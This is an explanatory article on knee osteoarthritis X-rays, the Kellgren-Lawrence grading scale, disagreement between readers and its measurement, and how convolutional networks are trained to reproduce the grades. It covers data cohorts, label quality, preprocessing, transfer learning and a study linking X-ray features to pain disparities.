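# Automated grading of knee osteoarthritis from X-rays: how the models work and how far they can be trusted

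## Knee osteoarthritis on X-ray and the Kellgren-Lawrence grade

Osteoarthritis is a chronic joint disease in which cartilage, the smooth tissue covering the ends of the bones, wears away and the bone beneath it changes. It causes pain, stiffness and loss of function. Kohn, Sassoon and Fernando (2016), in *Classifications in Brief*, reported that over 250 million people worldwide have the disease and that the knee accounts for 83% of its total burden. Doctors usually judge how far it has advanced from a plain X-ray, using the Kellgren-Lawrence (KL) grade, a score from 0 (no osteoarthritis) to 4 (severe). Since about 2016, researchers have trained neural networks to assign the same score. Their training data are grades assigned by people, so any ambiguity in the scale also affects the networks' output.

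### What an X-ray shows of a worn knee

In the knee, cartilage coats the ends of the thigh bone and shin bone, and two crescent-shaped pads, the menisci, sit between them. Bone blocks much of an X-ray beam and appears white. Cartilage lets most of the beam through and leaves no outline, so an X-ray of a healthy knee shows two white bones with a dark gap between them. Radiologists call this gap the joint space, though cartilage and meniscus fill it. As the cartilage thins, the bones move closer together and the gap narrows. A reader (anyone who grades the film, whether radiologist, surgeon or radiographer) infers cartilage loss from this narrowing, but can be wrong because a damaged meniscus also narrows the gap.

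The remaining signs are in the bone, and the reader can see them directly. Osteophytes are bony outgrowths at the edge of the joint that look like small lips or spurs on the corners of the bones. Sclerosis is a hardening of the bone just under the cartilage that appears as a whiter band. Small cysts with hard walls may form in the same place. Late in the disease, the ends of the bones lose their shape. Osteoarthritis also inflames the lining of the joint, as *Association between alcohol consumption and osteoarthritis prevalence in Korea* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) notes in its definition of the disease, but a plain X-ray shows very little of this inflammation.

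### The five grades

The scale grew out of work on rheumatism among English coal miners. J. H. Kellgren had found that doctors disagreed widely when reading the same hand X-rays. Kellgren and Lawrence (1957), in *Radiological Assessment of Osteo-Arthrosis*, therefore proposed five grades and a set of standard films to compare new X-rays with. They meant the scale for field surveys and clinical trials, and applied it to eight joints, including the knee.

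The 1957 paper gave each grade a one-word name: none, doubtful, minimal, moderate or severe. Kellgren and Lawrence also listed the signs they took as evidence of osteoarthritis, but they did not say which signs went with which grade. The criteria that people now attribute to the paper come from a 1963 atlas of standard X-rays, which the World Health Organization adopted for population studies. Schiphof (2012), in *Identifying Knee Osteoarthritis*, treats the atlas wording as the original description. The table below uses that wording, with the 1957 names alongside.

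| Grade | Name in 1957 | Osteophytes | Joint space | Sclerosis and bone ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No narrowing | No change |
| 1 | Doubtful | Possible lipping | Doubtful narrowing | No criterion |
| 2 | Minimal | Definite | Possible narrowing | No criterion |
| 3 | Moderate | Moderate, multiple | Definite narrowing | Some sclerosis, possible deformity |
| 4 | Severe | Large | Marked narrowing | Severe sclerosis, definite deformity |

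The Kellgren-Lawrence (KL) criteria use vague adjectives and give no measurements in millimetres. Grade 1 is defined by doubtful narrowing and a possible osteophyte, so what separates it from grade 0 is largely the reader's uncertainty. Grade 2 needs a "definite" osteophyte, but the criteria set no size at which a possible osteophyte becomes definite. Grade 2 also needs only "possible narrowing", so the joint space may be entirely normal. Other scales do use measurements. The International Knee Documentation Committee's scale, which Kohn and colleagues reproduce, puts a joint space of 2 to 4 mm in one class and anything under 2 mm in the next. Because KL grades have no such threshold, a network trained on them can only learn where a particular group of readers tended to draw the line.

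Schiphof searched for population studies that said they used the original criteria and found five different descriptions of the grades. One required an unimpaired joint space at grade 2. Another defined grade 3 as moderate osteophytes "and/or" definite narrowing. Under that wording, a knee with moderate osteophytes and no narrowing can be grade 3, but it should stay at grade 2 under the 1963 wording, which requires both features. Two long-running cohorts, Framingham in the United States and Chingford in England, published different descriptions at different times, though Schiphof notes that perhaps only the printed text changed and the readers kept grading the same way.

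A reader can score each sign separately instead of giving a single KL grade. The usual tool for this is the Osteoarthritis Research Society International (OARSI) atlas, published in 1995 and revised in 2007. The reader compares the X-ray with the atlas's example images and, according to Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, gives six scores from 0 to 3. Four are for osteophytes (on the inner and outer sides of the thigh bone and of the shin bone), and two are for narrowing in the inner and outer halves of the joint. The reader can also note sclerosis, and wear of the bone on the inner side of the shin.

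KL grades do not convert exactly to OARSI narrowing scores. Readers for the Multicenter Osteoarthritis Study (MOST), a US research cohort, record both. According to the MOST reading protocol, a knee at KL grade 3 usually has a narrowing score above 1, and a knee at grade 4 usually has a score of 3. MOST also created a code that is not on the standard KL scale, 1.9, for knees with a definite osteophyte but no narrowing, which were difficult to grade. It counts a 1.9 as no osteoarthritis at visits up to 84 months, but as osteoarthritis at the 144- and 168-month visits. At the original participants' first visit, readers did not use the code and graded such knees 2. Anyone who rounds 1.9 to 1 or 2 before training a model is therefore choosing, perhaps without noticing, whether these knees count as having osteoarthritis.

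### Why the view matters

The width of the gap depends on both the knee and how the person stood. Kellgren and Lawrence worked from anteroposterior (AP) films, taken with the beam passing through the knee from front to back. In the modern version, the person stands with straight legs so that body weight presses the bones together. *Interleukin-6 is a significant predictor of radiographic knee osteoarthritis* describes the Chingford researchers' fairly strict protocol. The backs of the knees touch the film cassette, the kneecap sits centrally over the thigh bone, and the beam comes from a metre away and enters 2.5 cm below the kneecap's tip.

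The main alternative is a standing view with the knees bent and the beam running from back to front (posteroanterior, or PA). In a fixed-flexion view, all patients bend their knees to the same position. The Rosenberg view uses a 45° bend.

Bending the knee brings a different part of the thigh bone into contact with the shin bone. Cartilage often wears first on the part that carries weight in mid-bend, so the gap between the bones can look wide when the knee is straight and narrow when it is bent. If the X-ray beam isn't parallel to the top of the shin bone, the front and back rims of that surface appear at different heights on the image and partly cover the gap.

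Some evidence favours X-raying the knee bent. Kohn and colleagues describe how Wright compared KL grades on films from 632 patients in a study of repeat ligament surgery with what surgeons saw inside the joint through an arthroscope, a thin camera. The rank correlation was 0.42 for the Rosenberg view and 0.30 for the AP view, where 1 would mean that the two methods gave the knees the same order. Neither figure is high, so even on the Rosenberg view the grade is a rough guide to the state of the cartilage.

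The KL criteria do not specify a position, and Schiphof notes that a half-bent knee may get a different grade from a straight one. Hospitals do not use one standard view either. *AI Boosts Accuracy and Interobserver Agreement of Knee Osteoarthritis Grading*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), covers a study at three European teaching hospitals. The X-rays in that study were standing PA images, standing AP images, or AP images of the whole leg stitched together from several exposures.

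### What people use the grade for

Researchers generally define radiographic knee osteoarthritis as grade 2 or higher. Kang and colleagues applied this definition to 7,072 Koreans aged 50 and over who had a knee grade in a national health survey. About 33% had grade 2 or above, and another 25% had grade 1. If the readers had been slightly more willing to call an osteophyte definite, many of the people with grade 1 would have been counted as having osteoarthritis, even though their knees were the same.

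For an individual patient in the United States, the border between grades 2 and 3 can matter more. Several health insurers there require a grade of 3 or 4 before they will approve a knee replacement, according to the RSNA article. Kohn and colleagues cite about 302,000 knee replacements in 2010 among people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for those over 65. An insurer's cut-off gives the grade more weight than they advise, since they caution that doctors should use it together with the patient's history and an examination.

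Drug developers use the grade to choose which patients to enrol in trials. In the RSNA article, the radiologist John Carrino says the US Food and Drug Administration recommends it as the radiographic entry criterion for knee osteoarthritis trials. Misgrading would admit patients whose knees are too healthy or too damaged for the drug to show an effect.

### The two cohorts behind the models

Nearly all the networks in this field use data from two American research projects that X-rayed volunteers repeatedly over many years. The larger is the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), which holds images from 4,796 people aged 45 to 79, 58.5% of them women. Its staff recruited people in Columbus, Providence, Baltimore and Pittsburgh who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. According to a study of the cohort by Felson and colleagues, one way to qualify was to have frequent pain and a KL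 grade of at least 2 in the same knee. *OAI Examination Measures* (2015) lists a standing fixed-flexion PA film of both knees at the screening visit and at seven later visits, the last of them ten or eleven years on.

MOST is the smaller of the two. MOST's *Recruitment and Sampling* (2023) reports that the study enrolled 3,026 people between 2003 and 2005, split almost evenly between Alabama and Iowa and recruited mainly by mass mailing. They were 50 to 79 years old, and about 60% were women and about 15% African American. They had osteoarthritis or a reason to expect it (knee symptoms, an old injury or operation, or excess weight). Between 2016 and 2018 the study added about 1,500 people with early or mild knee trouble. These details come from the *MOST* page of AgingResearchBiobank, the US National Institute on Aging's archive, which now distributes the images and bars their commercial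 use.

MOST also used standing fixed-flexion PA films, plus a side view of each knee. The original participants returned at 30, 60 and 84 months, some also at 15 months, and part of the group again at 144 and 168 months. At those last two visits, the study no longer X-rayed original participants' knees that had already reached grade 3 or 4, so the late films are skewed towards mild disease.

Two expert readers at Boston University graded each MOST participant's films without knowing the person's clinical details, and disagreements went to adjudication. They viewed films from different visits side by side, knowing the order. A reader who can see that a tiny spur had grown by the next visit has good reason to call it real. A network given only the first film lacks that information, yet developers score it against the reader's grade. The same Boston group is the principal reader for OAI, so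 a model trained on OAI and tested on MOST is tested on new patients and clinics but largely the same grading habits.

Grades are unevenly distributed in both OAI and MOST. In *Accurate, automated classification of radiographic knee osteoarthritis severity using a novel method*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2024) used all 63,688 usable graded images from the two projects. Of the OAI images they trained on, 39.8% were grade 0 and 3.9% were grade 4. In MOST, 7.4% were grade 4. The OAI images average almost ten per participant.

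### Convolutional networks and the three sets of images

A digital X-ray is a grid of numbers, one brightness value for each pixel. Most automated KL graders process this grid with a convolutional neural network, which applies filters to it. A filter is a small square of weights, say three by three. The program lays it over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the brightness underneath, adds up the nine products, then moves the filter along and repeats. Suppose the weights are −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right. The sum is 0 over a patch of uniform brightness. Over the edge of a bone, with brightness 0.2 in the left column and 0.8 in the right, the sum is 3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.8. Sliding the filter across the whole image therefore produces a map of vertical edges. The next layer of filters works on such maps instead of the raw image and can respond to combinations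 of edges, such as the corner of a bone with a spur on it. Deeper layers take in larger regions. The last layer produces five numbers, one per grade, and the program reports the grade with the highest number. During training, the computer repeatedly compares the network's answers with human grades and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

Developers divide their images into three sets. The network learns its weights from the training set. Developers use the validation set to compare versions of the model and make the choices that training leaves open. They keep the test set aside until those choices are final, so that they can use it to estimate how the model will perform on new patients. Lee and colleagues had 37,462 training images and 9,186 validation images, all from OAI, and 17,040 test images, all from MOST. Their system combined four networks. On the validation set, a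 plain sum of the four outputs graded knees too severely, so they doubled the weight of the two networks they had trained to tend toward lower grades. If they had made that adjustment using the test images, the test results would have overstated the system's accuracy. They also kept all of a person's images together in either training or validation, because X-rays of the same knee a year apart look very similar.

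## Reader disagreement and what the grade leaves out

A network trained on KL grades can go wrong because of two problems with the grades themselves. Readers may give the same film different grades, which is a failure of reliability. Or they may agree on grades that only loosely match the state of the joint or the patient's pain, which is a failure of validity. If every doctor in a hospital graded every knee 2, the grades would be perfectly reliable but would not distinguish healthy knees from arthritic ones.

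### Putting a number on agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of knees to which two readers give the same grade. It treats a split between 0 and 4 the same as a split between 0 and 1, and it gives readers credit for matches that would have happened by chance. Quadratic weighted kappa corrects both faults. It squares the difference between the two grades for each knee, so a one-grade disagreement counts as 1, a two-grade disagreement as 4 and a four-grade disagreement as 16. It then compares the average of these squares over all the knees with the average expected if each reader kept the same overall mix of grades but assigned them to knees at random.

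Kappa = 1 − (observed mean squared difference ÷ mean squared difference expected by chance)

Identical readings give 1, and readings no better than chance give 0.

Suppose two readers grade the same 100 knees and each puts 20 knees in every grade. They agree on 70 knees and differ by one grade on the other 30, so the observed mean squared difference is 0.30. If their grades were unrelated, all 25 possible pairs of grades would be equally likely. Five pairs have matching grades, eight differ by one grade, six by two, four by three and two by four. The squared differences add up to 8 + 24 + 36 + 32 = 100, so the mean squared difference expected by chance is 100/25 = 4. Kappa is 1 − 0.30/4 = 0.925.

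Other versions of kappa use the same recipe with different costs, and they give very different answers for the same hundred knees.

| Version of kappa | Cost of being 1 grade apart | Cost of being 4 grades apart | Observed average | Chance average | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.625 |
| Linear weighted | 1 | 4 | 0.30 | 1.60 | 0.81 |
| Quadratic weighted | 1 | 16 | 0.30 | 4.00 | 0.925 |

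Many studies report an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) instead. This is the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between knees rather than differences between readings of the same knee. With two readers, the usual form of the ICC is almost equal to quadratic weighted kappa. Both depend on the mix of grades in the sample, so figures from different groups of patients are only roughly comparable.

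### How well readers agree

Kellgren and Lawrence tested their scale in 1957. As Kohn and colleagues recount, two observers read 510 films of eight joints from 85 people aged 55 to 64. The correlation between the observers was 0.83 for the knee, the best of any joint, and 0.10 for the wrist. But correlation doesn't measure consistent differences between readers. If one always graded one step above the other, the correlation would still be 1. The two observers do seem to have differed consistently, because their counts of how many people had osteoarthritis, over all the joints, were 31% above and below the average. When one observer read the films twice, the counts were only 5% above and below the average, so much of the difference between the observers came from consistent differences in how they graded.

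Later studies vary a good deal. *Comparative evaluation of three semi-quantitative radiographic grading techniques for knee osteoarthritis* (Jordan, Renner and colleagues, 2008), which other papers usually cite under the name Gossec, compared ways of scoring knees for a joint task force of two osteoarthritis research bodies. *Osteoarthritis Classification Scales* (Wright, Ross and colleagues, 2014) is the study of repeat ligament surgery whose arthroscopy results appeared in the previous section. *Validity and sensitivity to change of three scales for the radiographic assessment* (Sheehy, Culham and colleagues, 2015) quotes an earlier figure for the MOST readers. The table also includes four studies that Kohn and colleagues describe.

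| Study | Readers | Films | Agreement between readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kellgren and Lawrence, 1957 | Two observers | Knees of people aged 55 to 64 | Correlation 0.83 |
| Framingham, 1987 | Two bone and joint radiologists | Similar numbers from each grade, mean age 73 | ICC 0.85 |
| Scott | Two radiologists, two rheumatologists | 30, similar numbers from each grade | ICC 0.68 |
| Günther and Sun | One experienced surgeon, two trainees | Not stated by Kohn and colleagues | ICC 0.81 |
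| Jordan and colleagues | Two rheumatologists | 50, straight-leg view | Weighted kappa 0.56 |
| MOST, quoted by Sheehy and colleagues | Expert readers | MOST films | Cohen's kappa 0.66 |
| Wright and colleagues | Three orthopaedic surgeons | 632 patients, mean age 28 | ICC 0.38 (AP), 0.54 (Rosenberg) |

The lowest figures come from the youngest patients, most of whom probably had little to see on the film. The surgeons in that study had reviewed the grading scales together beforehand to settle any inconsistencies, but still reached only 0.38 on straight-leg films. The Framingham figure comes from experienced specialists reading films picked to cover the whole scale evenly, so it is closer to a best case than to routine clinical practice. AI assistance can also raise agreement between readers, according to RSNA.

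Readers do not always agree with themselves either. When a reader in Jordan and colleagues' study graded the same straight-leg films again, weighted kappa was 0.61, only slightly higher than the 0.56 between two readers. Most of the disagreement in this study looks random, unlike in 1957. When readers measured the joint space and sorted the widths into categories, agreement between them rose to 0.86.

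Developers often compare their networks with reader kappas, so the version of kappa matters. Tiulpin, Thevenot and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis from Plain Radiographs*, list reader kappas of 0.56, 0.66 and 0.67 and call all of them quadratic. Two of these match figures in the table that may not be quadratic. Jordan and colleagues describe 0.56 only as a weighted kappa, and Kohn and colleagues give an ICC of 0.72 for the same study's 50 films. Quadratic kappa and the ICC should nearly coincide, so the 0.56 probably uses linear weights. Sheehy and colleagues call 0.66 Cohen's kappa, which normally means the unweighted version. In the worked example above, an unweighted kappa of 0.625 corresponded to a quadratic kappa of 0.925, so the MOST readers' quadratic kappa may be far higher than 0.66.

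### Where the disagreements fall

Most disagreements are between neighbouring grades. *Cross‐Institutional Five‐Class Kellgren–Lawrence Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis via Multitask Deep Learning* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) describes the border between grades 0 and 1 as especially ambiguous, as expected from the vague wording of grade 1.

The choice between competing descriptions of the grades matters most at the border between grade 0 and grade 1. In *Impact of different descriptions of the Kellgren and Lawrence classification criteria* (2011), Schiphof, de Klerk and colleagues had two readers grade knees from 3,071 people in the Rotterdam Study, a Dutch population cohort. The readers used the original wording on 90% of the films and each of the four alternatives on a random 20%. All four alternatives put more people at grade 1 or above than the original did, and agreement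 with the original at that cut-off was low. At grade 2 and grade 3 the wording made little difference to the number of cases. The wording also affected how consistently the readers graded. Kohn and colleagues report weighted kappas of 0.63 to 0.69 for three of the alternatives, 0.41 for the original and 0.35 for the remaining one.

Descriptions of grade 2 also differ over the joint space. One requires minimal narrowing, which excludes a knee with a definite osteophyte and a normal joint space. Another describes the joint space as "unimpaired" and would include that knee. In *Defining the presence of radiographic knee osteoarthritis* (2015), a single trained physician graded 1,178 knees from 621 people, so disagreement between readers did not affect the counts. Requiring both a definite osteophyte and possible narrowing gave 167 cases, or 14.2%. Requiring only a definite osteophyte gave 203,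 or 17.3%. The OARSI atlas criteria gave 309, or 26.2%.

The 36 knees whose classification depends on the wording of grade 2 are only 3% of the sample, which may be why the Rotterdam readers saw little change at that cut-off. But they make up more than a sixth of the cases under the wider definition. A developer who pools two datasets with different wordings gives the network contradictory labels for knees like these.

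### Choosing the grade that counts as correct

Training or evaluating a network requires a reference standard, the grade treated as correct for each X-ray.

The cheapest labels come from one reader. In *Independent associations of socioeconomic factors with disability and pain in adults*, one radiologist graded every film, with a kappa of 0.89 on repeat readings and 0.86 against another reader. Labels like these are consistent, but they also carry all of that radiologist's habits, which can't be detected from the data.

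Taking the majority vote of three readers reduces some grading errors and increases others. Suppose each reader independently has a 70% chance of grading a certain kind of borderline knee correctly and otherwise grades it one step too low. The majority is then right 78% of the time. If a shared habit lowers each reader's chance to 30%, the majority is right only 22% of the time.

Adjudication saves labour because an extra reader sees only the disputed films. In a typical arrangement, described in *Association between knee osteoarthritis and volumetric bone mineral density*, two radiologists read every film without knowing each other's grades. Where they differed, a third reader with more than 20 years in rheumatology joined them to reach a consensus.

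The details of such a scheme can shift the results. *Absence of pain in subjects with advanced radiographic knee osteoarthritis* reports that in the Korean national health survey, two radiologists graded each film and a third settled disagreements of more than one grade. When the two differed by one grade, the survey used the higher. If eight of the 30 disagreements in the worked example of 100 knees were between grades 1 and 2, four in each direction, each reader alone would count 60 knees with osteoarthritis, while the survey's rule would give 64.

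Alkhatatbeh and colleagues went furthest, discarding the films their readers disagreed on. Eight musculoskeletal readers divided up 3,162 X-rays from a hospital in Guangzhou, then swapped, so that a second person graded each film without seeing the first grade. The team kept the 2,295 films with two identical grades and dropped the other 867 (27%). This makes the labels more consistent, but the dropped films are likely to be the borderline ones, on which a doctor would most want a second opinion. Grading the remaining films is easier for a network than grading those in a clinic, where doctors can't exclude patients whose X-rays are hard to grade. Two readers with the same grading habit can also agree on the same wrong grade.

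### Can a network be more reliable than its teachers?

A common objection to these networks holds that they cannot rise above the people who labelled their training data. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. The network's only information about what makes a knee grade 2 comes from readers' grades.
2. Those grades contain errors, because two readers who grade one film differently cannot both be right.
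3. A network that learns the grades well also learns the errors.
4. So the network can be no more reliable than the readers.

The first premise holds for any network trained on KL grades alone. The second is hard to dispute, although there may be no correct answer for a truly borderline knee. The problem is with the third premise.

Suppose a thousand training images show knees that look alike, each with a small but definite spur that makes it a true grade 2. Readers grade such a knee 2 in 70% of cases and 1 in the other 30%. The network cannot distinguish the wrongly labeled images from the rest, so the best it can do is learn a probability of 0.7 for grade 2 and 0.3 for grade 1. It then reports the more likely grade, 2, every time. It makes no mistakes on these knees even though 30% of their training labels were wrong, so step 4 does not follow.

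Now suppose that the readers share a habit of calling such spurs doubtful, and label 70% of these knees grade 1. The same training leads the network to report grade 1 every time, so it is always wrong, while the readers were right 30% of the time. Training averages out random errors but reproduces the ones that most readers share, so the objection still applies only to shared habits.

It is hard to know how much of the error in real labels is shared. The 1957 figures suggest steady differences between two readers, and a network trained on both readers' grades would grade somewhere between them. Jordan and colleagues' figures suggest random slips, which training can average out. In OAI and MOST, adjudication will have caught many slips, but it cannot catch a convention that the whole Boston reading group follows. Training a model on one cohort and testing it on the other would not reveal the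 convention either.

Averaging also needs many similar images. Grade 4 knees are scarce in OAI, and some appearances are much rarer. When a pattern has only a few examples, a large network can memorise their labels, including the wrong ones, so the original objection is strongest for unusual knees.

Errors in the test labels also limit the score a network can reach, because even a network that is always right will disagree with a wrong label. In the first example above, the perfect network matches a single reader on 70% of the knees, while two readers match each other on only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). So a network can agree with readers more often than they agree with one another, and developers sometimes present such a result as if it showed superhuman skill. The same holds for correlations. If two readers make independent errors of similar size and correlate at r, a network that always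 gave the true grade would correlate with either of them at the square root of r.

Tiulpin and colleagues' network reached a quadratic kappa of 0.83 against the OAI grades. The highest reader kappa they cite is 0.67. If that figure is also quadratic and kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, the most any network could reach against a single reader's labels is about 0.82, the square root of 0.67, so theirs was about at that limit. But OAI's grades went through more than one reader, which raises the limit, and if the cited kappas are unweighted, good readers may already have had quadratic kappas above 0.83. The published figures are not enough to tell whether the network was better or worse than a careful human.

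### The grade and the state of the joint

Agreement between readers cannot show whether the grade tracks the disease. For that, someone has to look at the joint by other means.

Sheehy and colleagues used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which shows cartilage directly. In 72 knees from MOST, they compared the KL grade with an MRI damage score out of 22 that covered cartilage, osteophytes, worn bone, marrow lesions and cysts. The rank correlation was high, at 0.836, partly because of the study's design. The researchers drew 18 knees from each of four bands of severity, although 976 of the 1,694 eligible knees were in the mildest band and only 117 in the worst. Spreading a sample out like this makes a correlation larger. The MRI score also counts osteophytes, which largely determine the lower KL grades. An earlier study cited by Sheehy and colleagues compared KL grades with cartilage defects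 alone and found a correlation of 0.55. Wright and colleagues, who examined knees through an arthroscope, found weaker correlations in much younger patients.

The grade is worse at tracking change in a knee over time. Sheehy and colleagues chose a second sample of 75 knees whose MRI scans had clearly worsened over 30 months. The change in KL grade had a correlation of only 0.50 with the change in MRI score, and the X-ray scales did not show the deterioration in many of the knees. A network that reproduced the readers' grades perfectly would miss it too.

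Wright and colleagues' results also show why better agreement should not be the only goal. Of the six scales they tested on bent-knee films, the Ahlbäck scale had the best agreement between surgeons (0.67) but the weakest correlation with the cartilage damage (0.29). The KL scale had lower agreement (0.54) and the strongest correlation (0.42). The margins of error on the two correlations overlap slightly, so the ranking isn't certain, but it has a plausible explanation. Most of the Ahlbäck scale covers joints that have already lost their gap and whose bone is wearing away. Surgeons can easily agree that a young patient's knee has not reached that stage, and their agreement reveals little about early damage.

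The KL grade omits some information by design. It does not cover the joint between the kneecap and the thigh bone, which can also have osteoarthritis. It gives one number for the whole knee, without recording which side has worn, and has no suitable category for a knee that has lost cartilage without growing osteophytes. Kohn and colleagues trace this last criticism to Spector and Cooper, who objected that the scale assumes a fixed order of osteophytes, then joint-space narrowing, then deformity.

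### The grade and the pain

People go to a doctor because a knee hurts, but pain is only loosely related to the grade. *Ultrasound Imaging in Knee Osteoarthritis*, a review, reports that about 15% of people with osteoarthritis on X-ray complain of knee pain. The share was higher in the study of socioeconomic factors mentioned above. Of its 782 participants with a grade of 2 or more, 471 (60%) also reported pain, aching or stiffness on most days in the same knee, and the other 40% did not. The two figures come from different questions put to different people, and neither is a fixed rate for the disease.

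The connection between grade and symptoms is clearer across large groups, especially at the higher grades. Kohn and colleagues report that in the Rotterdam data, people with grade 1 or above had 2.2 times the odds of knee complaints of people below that cut-off. The odds ratio was 4.3 for grade 2 or above and 18.3 for grade 3 or above, though the last figure has a wide margin of error (7.1 to 47.2). Jordan and colleagues found low correlations between X-ray scores and patients' symptoms in every dataset they used except the one drawn from the general community. Trials tend to enrol people who already have painful, visibly worn knees, so grades and symptoms vary less and a correlation is harder to detect.

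The loose match between KL grade and pain has consequences for fairness. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same KL grade. The cause may lie outside the knee, for instance in stress, or the extra pain may come from knee damage that the grade does not record. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Nature Medicine, 2021), Pierson, Cutler and colleagues tested the second explanation. They trained a convolutional network on OAI X-rays to predict each patient's own pain score instead of the KL grade. Its output was thus a new measure of severity, based on any image features that correlated with pain.

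They then measured how much of the racial gap in pain each measure accounted for. Suppose that Black patients score 10 points worse on average. If the gap is still 9.1 points among patients with equal KL grades, the grade accounts for 9% of it. If the gap shrinks to 5.7 points among patients with equal network scores, the network accounts for 43%. Pierson and colleagues found these two percentages, with a range of 3 to 16% for the radiologists' grade. Results were similar for patients with lower incomes and less education. The network explained less of the gap when the researchers trained it on less diverse groups of patients.

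If the finding holds, some patients are in pain from damage visible on their X-rays that the grade doesn't reflect. If their insurer requires grade 3 or 4 for a knee replacement, the grade may be keeping them from surgery.

The percentages leave another explanation open. A network trained to predict pain will use anything in the image that helps, including signs of who the patient is or where the X-ray was taken. If it could infer race from the X-ray, it could predict more pain for Black patients and account for part of the gap in pain without detecting any joint damage. The result about diverse training data fits both explanations, because a network that sees few Black patients can learn neither their patterns of joint damage nor a link between race and pain. It would help to know which features of the bone or joint space the network relies on, and whether doctors can learn to see them.

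*Machine learning models for clinical and structural knee osteoarthritis prediction* (Joseph, McCulloch and colleagues, 2025) reviews a 2022 study in which Guan and colleagues used OAI data to predict whose knee pain would get worse over 48 months. One model used age, gender, race, body mass index, current pain and KL grade. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient who worsened above one who did not, was 0.69. A convolutional network that saw only the X-ray reached 0.77, and a model that used the X-ray and the other data together reached 0.81. The first model already used race, so a network that only inferred race from the X-ray should not have beaten it. The X-ray therefore seems to hold information about pain that the KL grade leaves out. But Guan and colleagues tested on patients from the same cohort, and Joseph and colleagues point out that the result still needs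 checking on other X-ray systems and other populations.

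## How a convolutional network is trained to grade a knee

Most networks in this field learn to reproduce the KL grade, though Guan and colleagues trained theirs to predict pain. Before the network processes an X-ray, a program has to find the knee and convert that part of the image to a standard form. The developers also have to choose starting values for the weights and decide how heavily to penalize each kind of wrong answer during training.

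### From the film to the network's input

In this example, a doctor has ordered a standing X-ray of both knees for a 62-year-old woman and wants a grade for the left one. The steps below mostly follow the 2018 system of Tiulpin and colleagues, who published their code.

The program starts by locating the joint. Antony, McGuinness and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying Radiographic Knee Osteoarthritis Severity using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, first tried template matching. Their program slid a small window across a shrunken copy of the X-ray and kept the patch that looked most like one of 50 sample knee centres. This patch overlapped the true centre at least slightly in 54.4% of cases. They then trained a simple classifier to detect horizontal edges, which the ends of the two bones produce, and this raised the figure to 81.8%. The classifier still missed almost one knee in five completely,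 so they marked the joints by hand before comparing grading methods.

By 2018 the problem was much smaller, and Tiulpin and colleagues' locating program misplaced 1.5% of the test knees. They corrected those by hand, so their published scores apply only to well-cropped images. In a clinic, somebody would have to notice the bad crops. In *Automatic Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis on the Kellgren-Lawrence Scale from Radiographs*, Kondal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) trained a second neural network to draw a box around each knee, using 1,000 films they had marked up themselves. This network also distinguished left knees from right in 99% of cases. In *Automatic Grading of Individual Knee Osteoarthritis Features in Plain Radiographs*, Tiulpin and Saarakkala (2020) used a program that places landmarks along the outlines of the bones, then rotated each image until the top of the shin bone was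 level.

Next the program cuts out a square of fixed physical size, 140 by 140 mm. The image file records how wide each pixel is, so the program can convert millimetres to pixels. The crop is 700 pixels wide if the machine's pixels are 0.2 mm and 1,400 if they are 0.1 mm, but both crops show the same amount of bone. Without this step, the same joint space would look twice as wide on one machine as on the other. Tiulpin and colleagues then trimmed the square to 130 mm and shrank it to 300 by 300 pixels, which makes each pixel 0.43 mm wide. A 4 mm joint space spans about nine of these pixels and a 2 mm joint space fewer than five, so narrowing can show up as a difference of only a few rows of pixels.

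Some public copies of the OAI images no longer include the physical size of a pixel. *Knee-xRAI* (Irfan, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) used one of these copies, with images 224 pixels wide, and so could report joint widths only in pixels.

Next, the program standardizes contrast, because X-ray machines and exposure settings differ, and the same bone can be pale grey on one film and white on another. It sets everything below the 5th percentile of brightness to black and everything above the 99th to white, then stretches the rest over a fixed range. It also reduces the 65,536 possible brightness levels of the original file to 256. Tiulpin and colleagues acknowledge that this reduction may have lost some fine detail.

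A left knee is a mirror image of a right knee, so the program flips the X-ray of the woman's left knee. The inner side of the joint is then at the same edge of every image, and the network does not have to learn each pattern twice.

If her film were part of the training set, the program would also rotate it slightly and change its brightness and contrast at random each time it came up. This is called augmentation. Tiulpin and colleagues trained each network for 50,000 steps with 64 images per step, so an average training image came up about 170 times. Without augmentation, a network shown the identical image that often can memorise it. The random changes also prepare the network for films that are a little crooked or overexposed. The team also drew images of the rarer grades more often to even out the grades. Tiulpin and Saarakkala later tried several balancing schemes and found that none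 improved the scores.

### Starting from everyday photographs

Early programs relied on measurements that people designed. In 2009, Shamir's group applied Wndchrm, a program for classifying biomedical images, to knee X-rays. Wndchrm computes many numbers for each image, such as brightness statistics, contrast and measures of texture, and uses them to compare images.

Antony and colleagues used Wndchrm as their baseline on a set of 8,892 OAI knees. It distinguished grade 0 from grade 4 in 82.8% of cases, but grade 0 from grade 1 in only 51.5%. Across all five grades it was right 28.9% of the time. Grade 0 made up 38.6% of the knees, so if the test images had the same mix, a program that always answered 0 would have been right more often.

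They instead let a network find its own features. A few thousand X-rays are too few to train a large network well from random starting weights, so they used transfer learning, in which training on one task supplies the starting weights for another. They started with networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. The early layers of such a network respond to edges and textures, which X-rays also contain, even though everyday photographs have little else in common with X-rays of knees.

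Antony and colleagues used these networks in two ways. In one, they kept the weights fixed and trained a simple classifier on the outputs of a middle layer for each X-ray. The best version graded 53.4% of test knees correctly. In the other, called fine-tuning, they replaced the network's last layer with a new one and continued training the whole network on knees. They let the new layer learn ten times faster than the old ones to preserve what the network had learned from photographs. In the most successful case, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 50.8% to 57.6%.

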